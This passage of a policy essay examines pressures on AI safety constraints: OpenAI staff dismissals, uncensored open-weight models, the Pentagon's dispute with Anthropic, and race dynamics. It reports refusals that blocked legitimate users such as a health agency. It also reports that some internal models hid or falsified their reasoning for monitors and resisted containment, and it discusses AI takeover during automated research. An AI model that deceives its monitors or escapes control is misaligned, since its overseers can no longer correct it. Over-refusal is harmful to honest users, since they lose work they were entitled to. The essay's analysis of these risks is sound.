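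One objection is that the argument assumes an AI able to take over a country but obedient enough to hand the power to its master. Developers who can build AI that reliable have largely solved the problem of making AI do what people intend. Without that reliability, the plotter may lose control of his own coup. Some critics therefore see AI that acts for itself as the greater danger. But a human plot can also make it much easier for an AI with its own aims to take power, because the plotter has to trust the AI with weapons and remove the people who could have stopped it.

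Sceptics can also point out that armies are slow to replace people with AI and that rival states and companies would have capable AI of their own. These are good reasons to doubt that such a coup is close. They are less reassuring about later years, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army did not intervene.

The proposed safeguards carry risks too. Sharing the strongest systems with more institutions gives thieves more places to steal them from. A model that refuses unlawful orders has to judge what is lawful, and it could refuse a legitimate government in an emergency. The argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* is so far theoretical and provides no way to estimate how many leaders would attempt a coup, but it is a strong reason to have some constraints that leaders cannot waive for themselves.

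### What employees gain from a release

Employees of frontier developers usually receive part of their pay in shares, so a successful release can make them richer, while they bear only a tiny part of any harm to outsiders. In Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Shares can also discourage criticism. Under OpenAI's exit agreements until May 2024, former staff could lose shares they had already earned if they disparaged the company. Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken away shares for this reason.

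Status creates a similar incentive. A researcher can build a career on a leading model, but few people hear about an accident that a careful tester prevented. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, said when he resigned that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) also quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a pattern at several technology companies in which executives lose enthusiasm for a safety team, cut its funding and finally eliminate it in a reorganisation. Commercial pressure leaves staff short of computing power or colleagues, often without anyone telling them to do worse work.

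Deadlines are a more direct incentive. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to a letter by 20 Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, who cite The New York Times. If the account is accurate, executives put the release schedule ahead of a problem that the staff closest to it had identified.

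Professional duty, by contrast, gives safety researchers a reason to oppose weaker constraints. Many took their jobs because they feared the technology, and they care what colleagues at other organisations think of their work. They also know more than outsiders about how a model behaves. Since they are hard to replace, a threat to resign can change a company's decisions, though anyone who carries it out loses a well-paid job and any influence from inside.

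### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager.

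OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denies that the dismissals were "about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected a leak of model designs to an outside expert. The company had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety research group Redwood Research.

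The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

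In a joint letter on 8 October, the three said current employees had become afraid to speak. They also feared OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access, and urged the company to keep its promise to let them work inside it.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company with valuable models needs strict rules about secrets, and protecting those models from theft is itself a safety constraint. Disappearing messages make it harder to prove either a leak or innocence. But even a justified dismissal can frighten other staff if the company does not explain it, because they cannot tell which conversations are safe. Evidence of how OpenAI treated employees in other departments who broke the same rules would help clarify the company's motive. Without that evidence, a chilling effect is plausible, but the motive remains in dispute.

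### Doubts about the strongest models

Seven weeks later, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources said the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Those with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

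OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

Two dozen sources cannot show what thousands of employees think, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Still, the sources describe much the same problem at two competing companies, and neither company denied it when replying. Many employees at both companies also have a financial interest in early releases, which makes their doubts more credible. On this evidence, staff are as likely to defend constraints as to weaken them.

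Some people at the companies and in the wider research community suggest that developers keep future frontier models for internal use. This would protect the public from misuse by customers, but it would also give a few executives the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. And as Anthropic told Mills, keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### What the law offers a whistleblower

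The employees who signed the 2024 letter wanted companies to promise not to retaliate against anyone who made risk-related secrets public after other channels had failed. According to the text VentureBeat reprinted, they considered ordinary whistleblower law inadequate because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared involved nothing illegal. In a letter from Senator Schatz's office, senators asked OpenAI whether it had the same strict rules against retaliation and channels for whistleblowers that it required of its suppliers.

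California has since closed part of the gap. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law, but it protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The act covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and does not mention journalists or outside researchers.

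It is unclear how much the act could have helped the three researchers. They say they leaked nothing, and Korbak says he was doing his job by talking to METR. A law that protects people who report a danger may not protect someone whose ordinary work requires frank conversations with an auditor. The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Such a promise could cover those conversations, but it would be voluntary, and OpenAI would still decide what counted as mishandling a secret.

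### Why honest users and criminals want the same thing

A doctor may need to know what dose of a drug is fatal, and a novelist may want a convincing poisoning. A security researcher has to find a flaw before someone exploits it. A criminal could ask the same questions in much the same words, so refusals based only on the wording will sometimes block people with legitimate reasons to ask.

Suppose that 10,000 people ask about a sensitive subject and ten of them mean harm. A filter that blocks nine of those ten and only 1% of the others will also block about 100 honest people, or 11 for every person it stops who means harm. The numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever honest users greatly outnumber dangerous ones. Most complaints about refusals will come from people with a good case, and a supplier that listens to its customers will hear very little from the people the filter protects.

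Criminals gain from weaker constraints because a model can help them write convincing lies or harmful software faster than they could alone. They would also like to avoid a supplier that keeps records and can close their accounts.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run the model on their own computer and modify it. The developer's filters, monitoring and usage policy have no practical force there. The main remaining constraint is the model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests, which users can weaken by modifying the parameters. The developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

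Many people now publish models with this training removed. Garcia, May and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, searched the hosting platform Hugging Face for models from January 2024 to early March 2026. They counted 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 compressed copies suited to ordinary computers. At least 1,055 accounts had produced originals, and 61% of these had published only one. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, had earlier used a different method and found 11,598 such models, averaging 15,461 downloads each.

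| What the researchers counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New models per month, including copies (Lin and colleagues) | 42 (April 2023) | 872 (March 2025) |
| New originals per month (Garcia and colleagues) | About 89 (before November 2025) | About 338 (from November 2025) |
| New applications per month (Garcia and colleagues) | About 30 (mid-2024) | 140 to 188 (late 2025) |

The average implies about 179 million total downloads, but the number of users can't be read from that figure because one person or automated program can download a model many times. A few models account for much of the total, and the tenth most popular had about 2.6 million downloads.

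Garcia and colleagues also found 1,643 applications built with these models on the code-sharing site GitHub, and used an AI model to classify them. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning that developers designed them for purposes such as fraud or hacking. The other 75% could serve good or bad ends. General chatbots made up 37% of the total and cybersecurity tools 16%. These shares are rough because nobody checked the classifications against human judgements. Careful criminals are also unlikely to publish their work under a searchable name.

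Some of the demand is commercial. One AI service commissioned a modified model and sells access to it alongside mainstream ones. Hobbyists then made 73 further copies of that model. Deleting the original from a hosting site would not have removed these copies, and its maker could not have recalled them.

The danger depends on both what the model can do and whether it refuses. About 41% of the models and copies that Garcia and colleagues found were small enough to run on a laptop or a home computer, and removing the refusals from a weak model does not give it expert knowledge. Removing them from an open-weight model near the frontier would matter much more.

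### Fewer restrictions for people who pass a check

Suppliers can meet legitimate demand by checking who is asking. Under tiered access, the public gets a model with the usual restrictions, while customers who prove their identity and purpose get one with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's early release of Mythos to partners in cyber defence is one example. The supplier can still monitor these customers and withdraw their access.

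In the filter example, suppose 80 of the 100 honest people who are blocked pass such a check. Only 20 then go without an answer, and the public filter stays as strict as before. The check is the weak point, because if one of the ten dangerous people passes it with a stolen identity, he may face almost no filtering.

Critics charge that tiered access concentrates power. A hospital or a large security firm has lawyers and a recognised name, whereas a freelance researcher or a novelist may have neither. The supplier chooses who qualifies and can favour its best customers, and those who qualify gain abilities that their competitors lack. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make the system fairer. The reasoning in *AI-Enabled Coups* suggests that the number of independent groups in the highest tier also matters. Hundreds of universities, hospitals and security firms could monitor one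 another, but a tier with only one ministry and the developer's own executives would lack that protection.

Most people who want fewer refusals could do little harm with them. A novelist who wants a looser filter has no plan to hurt anyone, and a typical fraudster reaches one group of victims at a time, although a skilled attacker with a capable open-weight model could do far more. A handful of leaders could do great harm. Few of them may ever want to misuse an obedient model, but one who did could already have the computing power, the strongest systems and the authority to change the rules. A supplier can cut off a dangerous customer, but its employees cannot cut off their own chief executive, so limiting leaders requires a board, court or regulator that they do not control.

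## Why do armed forces press AI suppliers to drop restrictions?

An AI supplier has much less power over an army than over a fraudster, whose account it can close. A defence ministry buys on a large scale, answers to a government and can usually take its business to a rival. It may also deny that a supplier has any right to tell it how to fight. In 2026 the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, began to demand an any-lawful-use clause from every AI supplier. This contract term lets a government customer use a model for any lawful purpose, even if the supplier's usage policy forbids it.

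### Speed, control and reliability

In a memorandum issued on 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract for AI services. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

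Much of the memorandum is about speed. Hegseth calls military AI a race and wants the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, which he makes a primary criterion for future purchases. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said "Speed defines victory in the AI era" (quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*). If an enemy can find targets and plan attacks faster, caution may get soldiers killed. Slow approvals also leave troops with old models, which may be less reliable than new ones.

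Hegseth applied the same reasoning to alignment, which means getting an AI system to behave as the people responsible for it intend. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but did not estimate either risk. This judgement is much harder to defend for weapons than for a program that sorts invoices, where mistakes do little harm and a clerk can correct them. Hegseth made no exception for weapons, and one of the memorandum's seven leading projects will develop AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.

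Armed forces also want control over the AI they use, and would want it even if there were no race. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a secretary of war, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues that decisions about war must stay with accountable officials. It adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm.

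This argument is serious, but it is strongest against a supplier that wants to approve operations one by one. A ban written into a contract in advance leaves the military free to buy something else. In practice, though, a ban can also lead to case-by-case approval when the military needs an exception, and an officer under attack could not wait for the supplier's answer. Michael says that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a ban.

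Armed forces also fear that a model will fail or refuse when they need it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), nothing suggests that the agency suspected malice or negligence. A similar refusal in battle could do far more harm. Lawfare, a legal publication, reports that the government is concerned undisclosed limits based on a company's private view of morality could endanger troops and civilians.

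### Why an army might want limits

Fear that AI will fail also gives armed forces a reason to keep some limits. A language model can misread a situation or act on an instruction unexpectedly, and if it controls a weapon, soldiers may be the first to suffer. Commanders answer for the attacks they order. The law of war requires them to distinguish fighters from civilians, to take precautions, and to call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain. They cannot make these judgements properly if they cannot predict how a weapon will behave.

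The Pentagon had rules on autonomous weapons before the dispute. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and, for some autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before use. It does not ban weapons that choose and attack targets without further human input. A supplier that refuses to take part in fully autonomous warfare therefore sets a stricter limit than US policy does.

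The law of war still applies under an any-lawful-use clause. Defense One (2026) explains that AI need only meet the legal standard that the department applies to force in general, not a higher one. But Directive 3000.09 is a policy, not a statute, so a secretary can rewrite it. Hegseth's memorandum told officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with his new strategy, and its wording could allow the Barrier Removal Board to waive parts of the directive, though there is no public sign that the board has done so. A contractual ban would survive such a change, so a worried supplier has reason to want one, and a department that wants to set its own policy has reason to dislike it.

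Armed forces bear more of some harms than of others. A targeting system that fires on its own side hurts the army that bought it, so the army has a strong reason to test it. The army bears much less of the harm if the same system misidentifies foreign civilians, or if an intelligence agency uses AI to track its own citizens. In the inequality introduced earlier, s is high in the first case and low in the other two. This suggests that armed forces will defend constraints that make a weapon dependable and resist those that protect people outside the armed forces. The two limits at the centre of the Anthropic dispute fit this pattern only in part, because a ban on unreliable autonomous weapons also protects soldiers.

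### Two uses that Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for national security work were looser than those for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations. But they had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

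Neither ban had troubled the Pentagon much before. It had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. But in autumn 2025, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform meant to bring AI to the department's three million staff. During those talks, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two bans.

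Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. An agency can, for instance, buy some location data from brokers without a warrant. Searching millions of people's records used to take more analysts than any agency had, but AI could do it cheaply, and each step might be lawful. Anthropic also said that giving up the two limits would contradict its founding purpose, so its position was both moral and technical, as the Pentagon suspected.

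The Pentagon's spokesman said that the department had no interest in using AI for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal. If so, the bans would have barely limited what it planned to do. The two sides were arguing about who decides what counts as mass surveillance or a fully autonomous weapon, and who decides what is allowed if the law changes.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account is undisputed, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label designed for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act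 to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both essential and a danger to national security.

Amodei refused on 26 February and offered to help the department move to another supplier. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments that relied on them up to six months. About an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", ordered the designation, and announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

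### What the rival suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It said the deal ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions about people. OpenAI would provide the models only through the cloud, keep control of its safety filters, and involve staff with security clearances. The contract extracts it published also allowed use for all lawful purposes, and barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added more explicit language against surveillance of Americans.

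Amodei told his staff in a memo that soon leaked that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", though he later apologised for the memo's tone. His objection has some force, because if OpenAI's ban on autonomous weapons applies only where existing rules require human control, the Pentagon can narrow it by changing its policy. OpenAI had a good answer too, because a supplier that runs its own filters may notice a forbidden use and stop it. Anthropic could not see prompts on the Pentagon's systems or alter a model once the Pentagon had installed it, so its bans depended entirely on the Pentagon keeping its word. OpenAI's safeguards look stronger than Anthropic's bans did against uses that existing law forbids, but weaker against uses that the law might allow.

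The terms that Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted are less clear. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* mentions plans to put xAI's Grok on classified and unclassified networks. Press reports in the first half of 2026 said that both companies had agreed to lawful-use terms for classified work, but neither full contract appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether either company kept a limit that it can enforce. Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, which suggests that they asked for less, though he was bargaining at the time.

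### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth signed two formal designations on 3 March, each under a different law. The law firm Jones Walker explains that one law covers the whole federal procurement system and the other is a narrower defence statute. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, for sensitive military systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, for federal procurement generally |
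| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

Michael had written the memorandum that justified the designation. He argued that Anthropic became a greater risk as it insisted on terms stricter than the law, claimed a role in approving operations, was hostile in the press and questioned the use of Claude in a live operation. He also feared that the company could disable or change the model during a war.

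Judge Rita Lin in California rejected nearly all of this. Anthropic could not access Claude once it was on military systems, and the government eventually dropped its claim that the company could. It argued instead that a future update might contain something harmful, but the Pentagon and its contractors test each new model before they use it. An Anthropic employee had asked about the live operation, but Amodei had confirmed that the company did not object. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on a new contract.

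Lin concluded that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also held that the defence statute covers covert sabotage, not a supplier that argues openly about contract terms. Government lawyers replied that they would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence, and that judges should defer to the Pentagon on such predictions. An earlier legal analysis in Lawfare accepted that there were some real reliability concerns with Claude, but argued that the designation went beyond what the law allows.

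The appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic from the start, refusing in April to suspend the second designation. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military procurement during a conflict. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records this ruling and the later steps.

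The same three judges ruled on 25 September. Gregory Katsas, joined by Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude posed a risk the law covers, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. In their view, balancing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, and he had stayed within both the statute and the Constitution. Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of "supply chain risk". (The Clearinghouse's summary has her arguing that Anthropic did fit the definition. That would support the majority, so the word "not" has presumably dropped out.)

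The two rulings do not contradict each other outright, because they concern separate decisions under separate laws. Government lawyers made this point to the Washington court before it ruled, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But the rulings start from very different ideas of what a supplier may safely say. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

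Anthropic had considerable support from people with military experience in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). One brief came from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, and another from Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary. Only one brief supported the government. The former officials and officers were defending a supplier's right to disagree, and may not all have wanted Anthropic's limits on Claude.

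The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, as Lin said that the department may choose its own suppliers. The courts are deciding what a company can lose, beyond the contract, for refusing to drop restrictions.

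### How one clause reaches every supplier

The Pentagon's memorandum applies the same clause to any AI contract, and the Pentagon also wanted its contractors and their subcontractors to have the same freedom to use Claude. A supplier that keeps its restriction must therefore give up much of the defence market, while each of its rivals can gain by accepting. Most customers, by contrast, negotiate with one supplier at a time, and a supplier can turn down a single demand without much effect on the rest of its business.

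An example with invented numbers shows why this is effective. A defence ministry wants to buy one AI model, and three suppliers, A, B and C, offer equally good ones. The model is worth 100 to the ministry without restrictions and 80 with a ban on one disputed use. The winning supplier earns a profit of 60 if it keeps the ban and 40 if it drops it, because dropping it makes some staff leave and harms its reputation. If the best offers tie, the ministry picks one of them at random.

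If all three suppliers drop the ban, each has a one-in-three chance of earning 40, so its expected profit is about 13. If A alone keeps the ban, the ministry prefers B and C, whose offers are worth 100 to it. A then earns nothing, and the disputed use goes ahead anyway. However strongly A objects to the use, it has given up an expected profit of about 13 without protecting anyone.

| Situation | Value of the offers from A, B and C | What the ministry buys | Disputed use happens? |
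|---|---|---|---|
| Only A keeps the ban | 80, 100, 100 | B or C, without the ban | Yes |
| Only A keeps the ban, but its model is much better | 120, 100, 100 | A, with the ban | No |
| All three keep the ban | 80, 80, 80 | Any of them, with the ban | No |

If all three refuse, the ministry still buys a restricted model, because it prefers one to none. Each supplier then has a one-in-three chance of earning 60, an expected profit of 20, which is more than it would expect if all three gave in. But any one of them could drop the ban and win the contract for certain, earning 40, so each will keep refusing only if preventing the disputed use is worth more than 20 to it. If it is worth that much to all three, joint refusal can last, but so can joint acceptance, because no supplier gains by being the only one to refuse. The outcome then depends on what each expects the others to do, much as in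 the cooperation problem that Askell and colleagues describe.

Joint refusal would be more secure if suppliers agreed on it, but an agreement between competitors on the terms they offer may break competition law. Employees can coordinate more freely. Staff of OpenAI and Google, for example, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities while their employers were competing with it for defence work. A law banning the disputed use would be a simpler solution, because no rival could then offer it.

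A supplier that is hard to replace has more bargaining power. In the second row of the table, A's model is worth 120 to the ministry even with the ban, so A can refuse to lift the ban and still keep the contract. The ministry can respond by helping B and C improve until one of their models is worth more than 120 without a ban, or by threatening A's other business. If A would lose 90 elsewhere, refusing becomes much worse for it than giving up 20 of its profit. But the ministry must be willing to carry out the threat, which would leave it with a model worth 100 instead of 120.

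The Pentagon tried both. Claude had been the first frontier model on its classified networks. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the move was nearly complete, about seven months after Hegseth ordered it. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, at least ten times the $200 million maximum value of its July 2025 agreement. A company can more easily afford to lose a contract of that size over a principle than to lose billions in revenue.

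The government found Anthropic hard to replace entirely. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the designation in court, news reports said that the National Security Agency, part of the Department of War, had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model. A supplier's bargaining power seems to last as long as its technical lead, which in AI may be only a few months, so even a company that wants to keep limits on military use has another reason to race.

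Two earlier cases fit the first row of the table. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of its employees protested. The programme continued with other suppliers, and Palantir, a data analysis company, became one of the main ones. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after The Guardian reported that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. According to the newspaper's sources, the unit planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's decision may have slowed the surveillance but probably did not end it.

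The example leaves out some reasons to refuse. A company may win other customers or attract staff by keeping its limits, and a public refusal can push legislators to act. The example also assumes that the ministry either gets the disputed use or doesn't, but contracts can settle on something in between, as OpenAI's did, at least on paper. If the disputed use would do no harm, or would save lives, the market has worked well by defeating the ban.

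### The retreat from bans on military use

Developers had begun to drop their bans on military work well before the January memorandum.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, but kept a ban on developing weapons |
| Mid-2024 | Anthropic introduced exceptions for selected government agencies |
| November 2024 | Meta allowed US defence and security agencies and their contractors to use its Llama models |
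| February 2025 | Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms |
| Summer 2025 | The Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each |

The any-lawful-use clause cannot explain these changes, because it came later. The money from the agreements also explains little on its own, since $200 million over two years is little more than 1% of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But defence work can lead to larger contracts and win a company support in government when it wants permits, chips and favourable rules.

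OpenAI said its old policy wording hindered useful work such as cyber defence, and Google argued that democracies should lead in AI and work together on national security. A developer can sincerely believe this, particularly after Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed many people's views of defence work. A blanket ban on military use also covers hospitals, logistics and translation, where it prevents little harm. Dropping the blanket bans early therefore removed some rules that did no good, but it also left few other restrictions alongside the narrower bans. When Anthropic defended its last two bans in February 2026, it could not point to an industry standard.

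### China and other countries

China's armed forces face a similar problem but have less need to negotiate. Chinese law requires companies to assist intelligence work, and a Chinese developer that publicly refused its own military would be taking a great risk. No such refusal is publicly known, but Chinese developers could have doubts that outsiders would be unlikely to hear about.

Armies can also use open-weight models without asking the supplier to drop its restrictions. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence, although Meta's licence prohibited military use. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not recall copies that had already been downloaded. PLA procurement notices have since mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. These notices show what the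 PLA wants to buy, but reveal little about how well the systems work or whether soldiers use them.

Chinese officers have reasons for caution too. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University found that Chinese defence experts worried about unreliable AI, poor data and the difficulty of trusting a system they could not explain. The Communist Party also insists on firm control of its forces, which unpredictable weapons could undermine. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Hegseth argues for speed because of what rivals might do, but there is little public evidence that the PLA has accepted more risk than the Pentagon. Each side can see the other's ambitions much more easily than its safeguards, so both may overestimate how careless the other is.

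Other governments try to avoid depending on a foreign supplier. France's defence ministry announced an agreement with Mistral, a French developer, in January 2026, and plans to run Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. This protects the ministry if an American company withdraws its service, whether by choice or on its government's orders. It also makes it hard for Mistral to see how the ministry uses the models.

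### Limits on use and limits on the model

A usage policy and a model's training are separate constraints, so a supplier can drop one and keep the other. If Anthropic dropped a contractual ban on lethal autonomous warfare, Claude would be as reliable, honest and likely to follow instructions as before. The danger would come from customers using it for something it does badly.

A supplier could also keep every ban in its contract while releasing models with less testing. The order to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release may therefore matter as much for safety as the any-lawful-use clause, although it has attracted far less attention. A month is little time to learn how a model behaves in military systems its developer has never seen. Hegseth also listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove blockers. It is reasonable to remove a test that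 wastes a year, but the same order could also remove one that would have found a dangerous fault.

An any-lawful-use clause can still lead to changes in the model. A customer with a contractual right to every lawful use will object if the model refuses one, and the supplier may then train a version that refuses less. Anthropic already offers government customers a separate family of models, Claude Gov. These models are monitored only to a limited extent, and Anthropic cannot see the results. Vincent describes early use of other frontier models tuned for the military. Such versions are not necessarily less safe in general. They can serve an analyst who has to read about nerve agents without loosening the public's filters, as tiered access does for some civilian professionals.

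Refusals that might stop an unlawful order are the hardest to judge. Davidson and colleagues worry that AI could replace soldiers who would have refused to take part in a coup. An any-lawful-use clause does not require a model to obey an order to support a coup, because that order is unlawful. But a model trained to refuse as little as possible may not recognise that an order is unlawful, and a supplier that cannot see how the military uses its model will not find out. The Pentagon could reduce this risk without giving any company a veto if it specified which orders its models must refuse and tested whether they do.

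## Why do governments loosen the rules they set for AI, and when do they tighten them?

In February 2026 the Trump administration punished Anthropic for keeping two restrictions on Claude. In June it forced the company to withdraw a new model, apparently because officials had learned of a way around the model's restrictions. A government can want fewer constraints on its own use of AI and more on everyone else's. When it writes rules for the whole industry, it also has to consider rival states, investors who could build elsewhere, and companies that spend heavily to influence the law.

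### What a state might win by being first

A rule that slows a country's own developers may help a rival country catch up. How much safety a government will give up to prevent this depends on what it thinks the winner of the AI race would gain.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research group Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a defence supplier. The paper assumes that a country could gain a near-total advantage over its rivals if it alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. That country might be able to find its rivals' nuclear submarines and missile launchers, or shoot down whatever they fired, so that their weapons no longer deterred it. The paper calls this a "strategic monopoly" and says it might last for years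 or even indefinitely.

The fastest way to advance AI would be to hand AI research over to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if overall progress became only ten times as fast, a decade of development would take a year. They think people would probably lose control if this process ran at full speed, but fear that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

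*Superintelligence Strategy* does not advise any country to seek a monopoly on superintelligence, on the grounds that rivals would sabotage the attempt with cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. It argues that this threat already deters the major powers, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation does.

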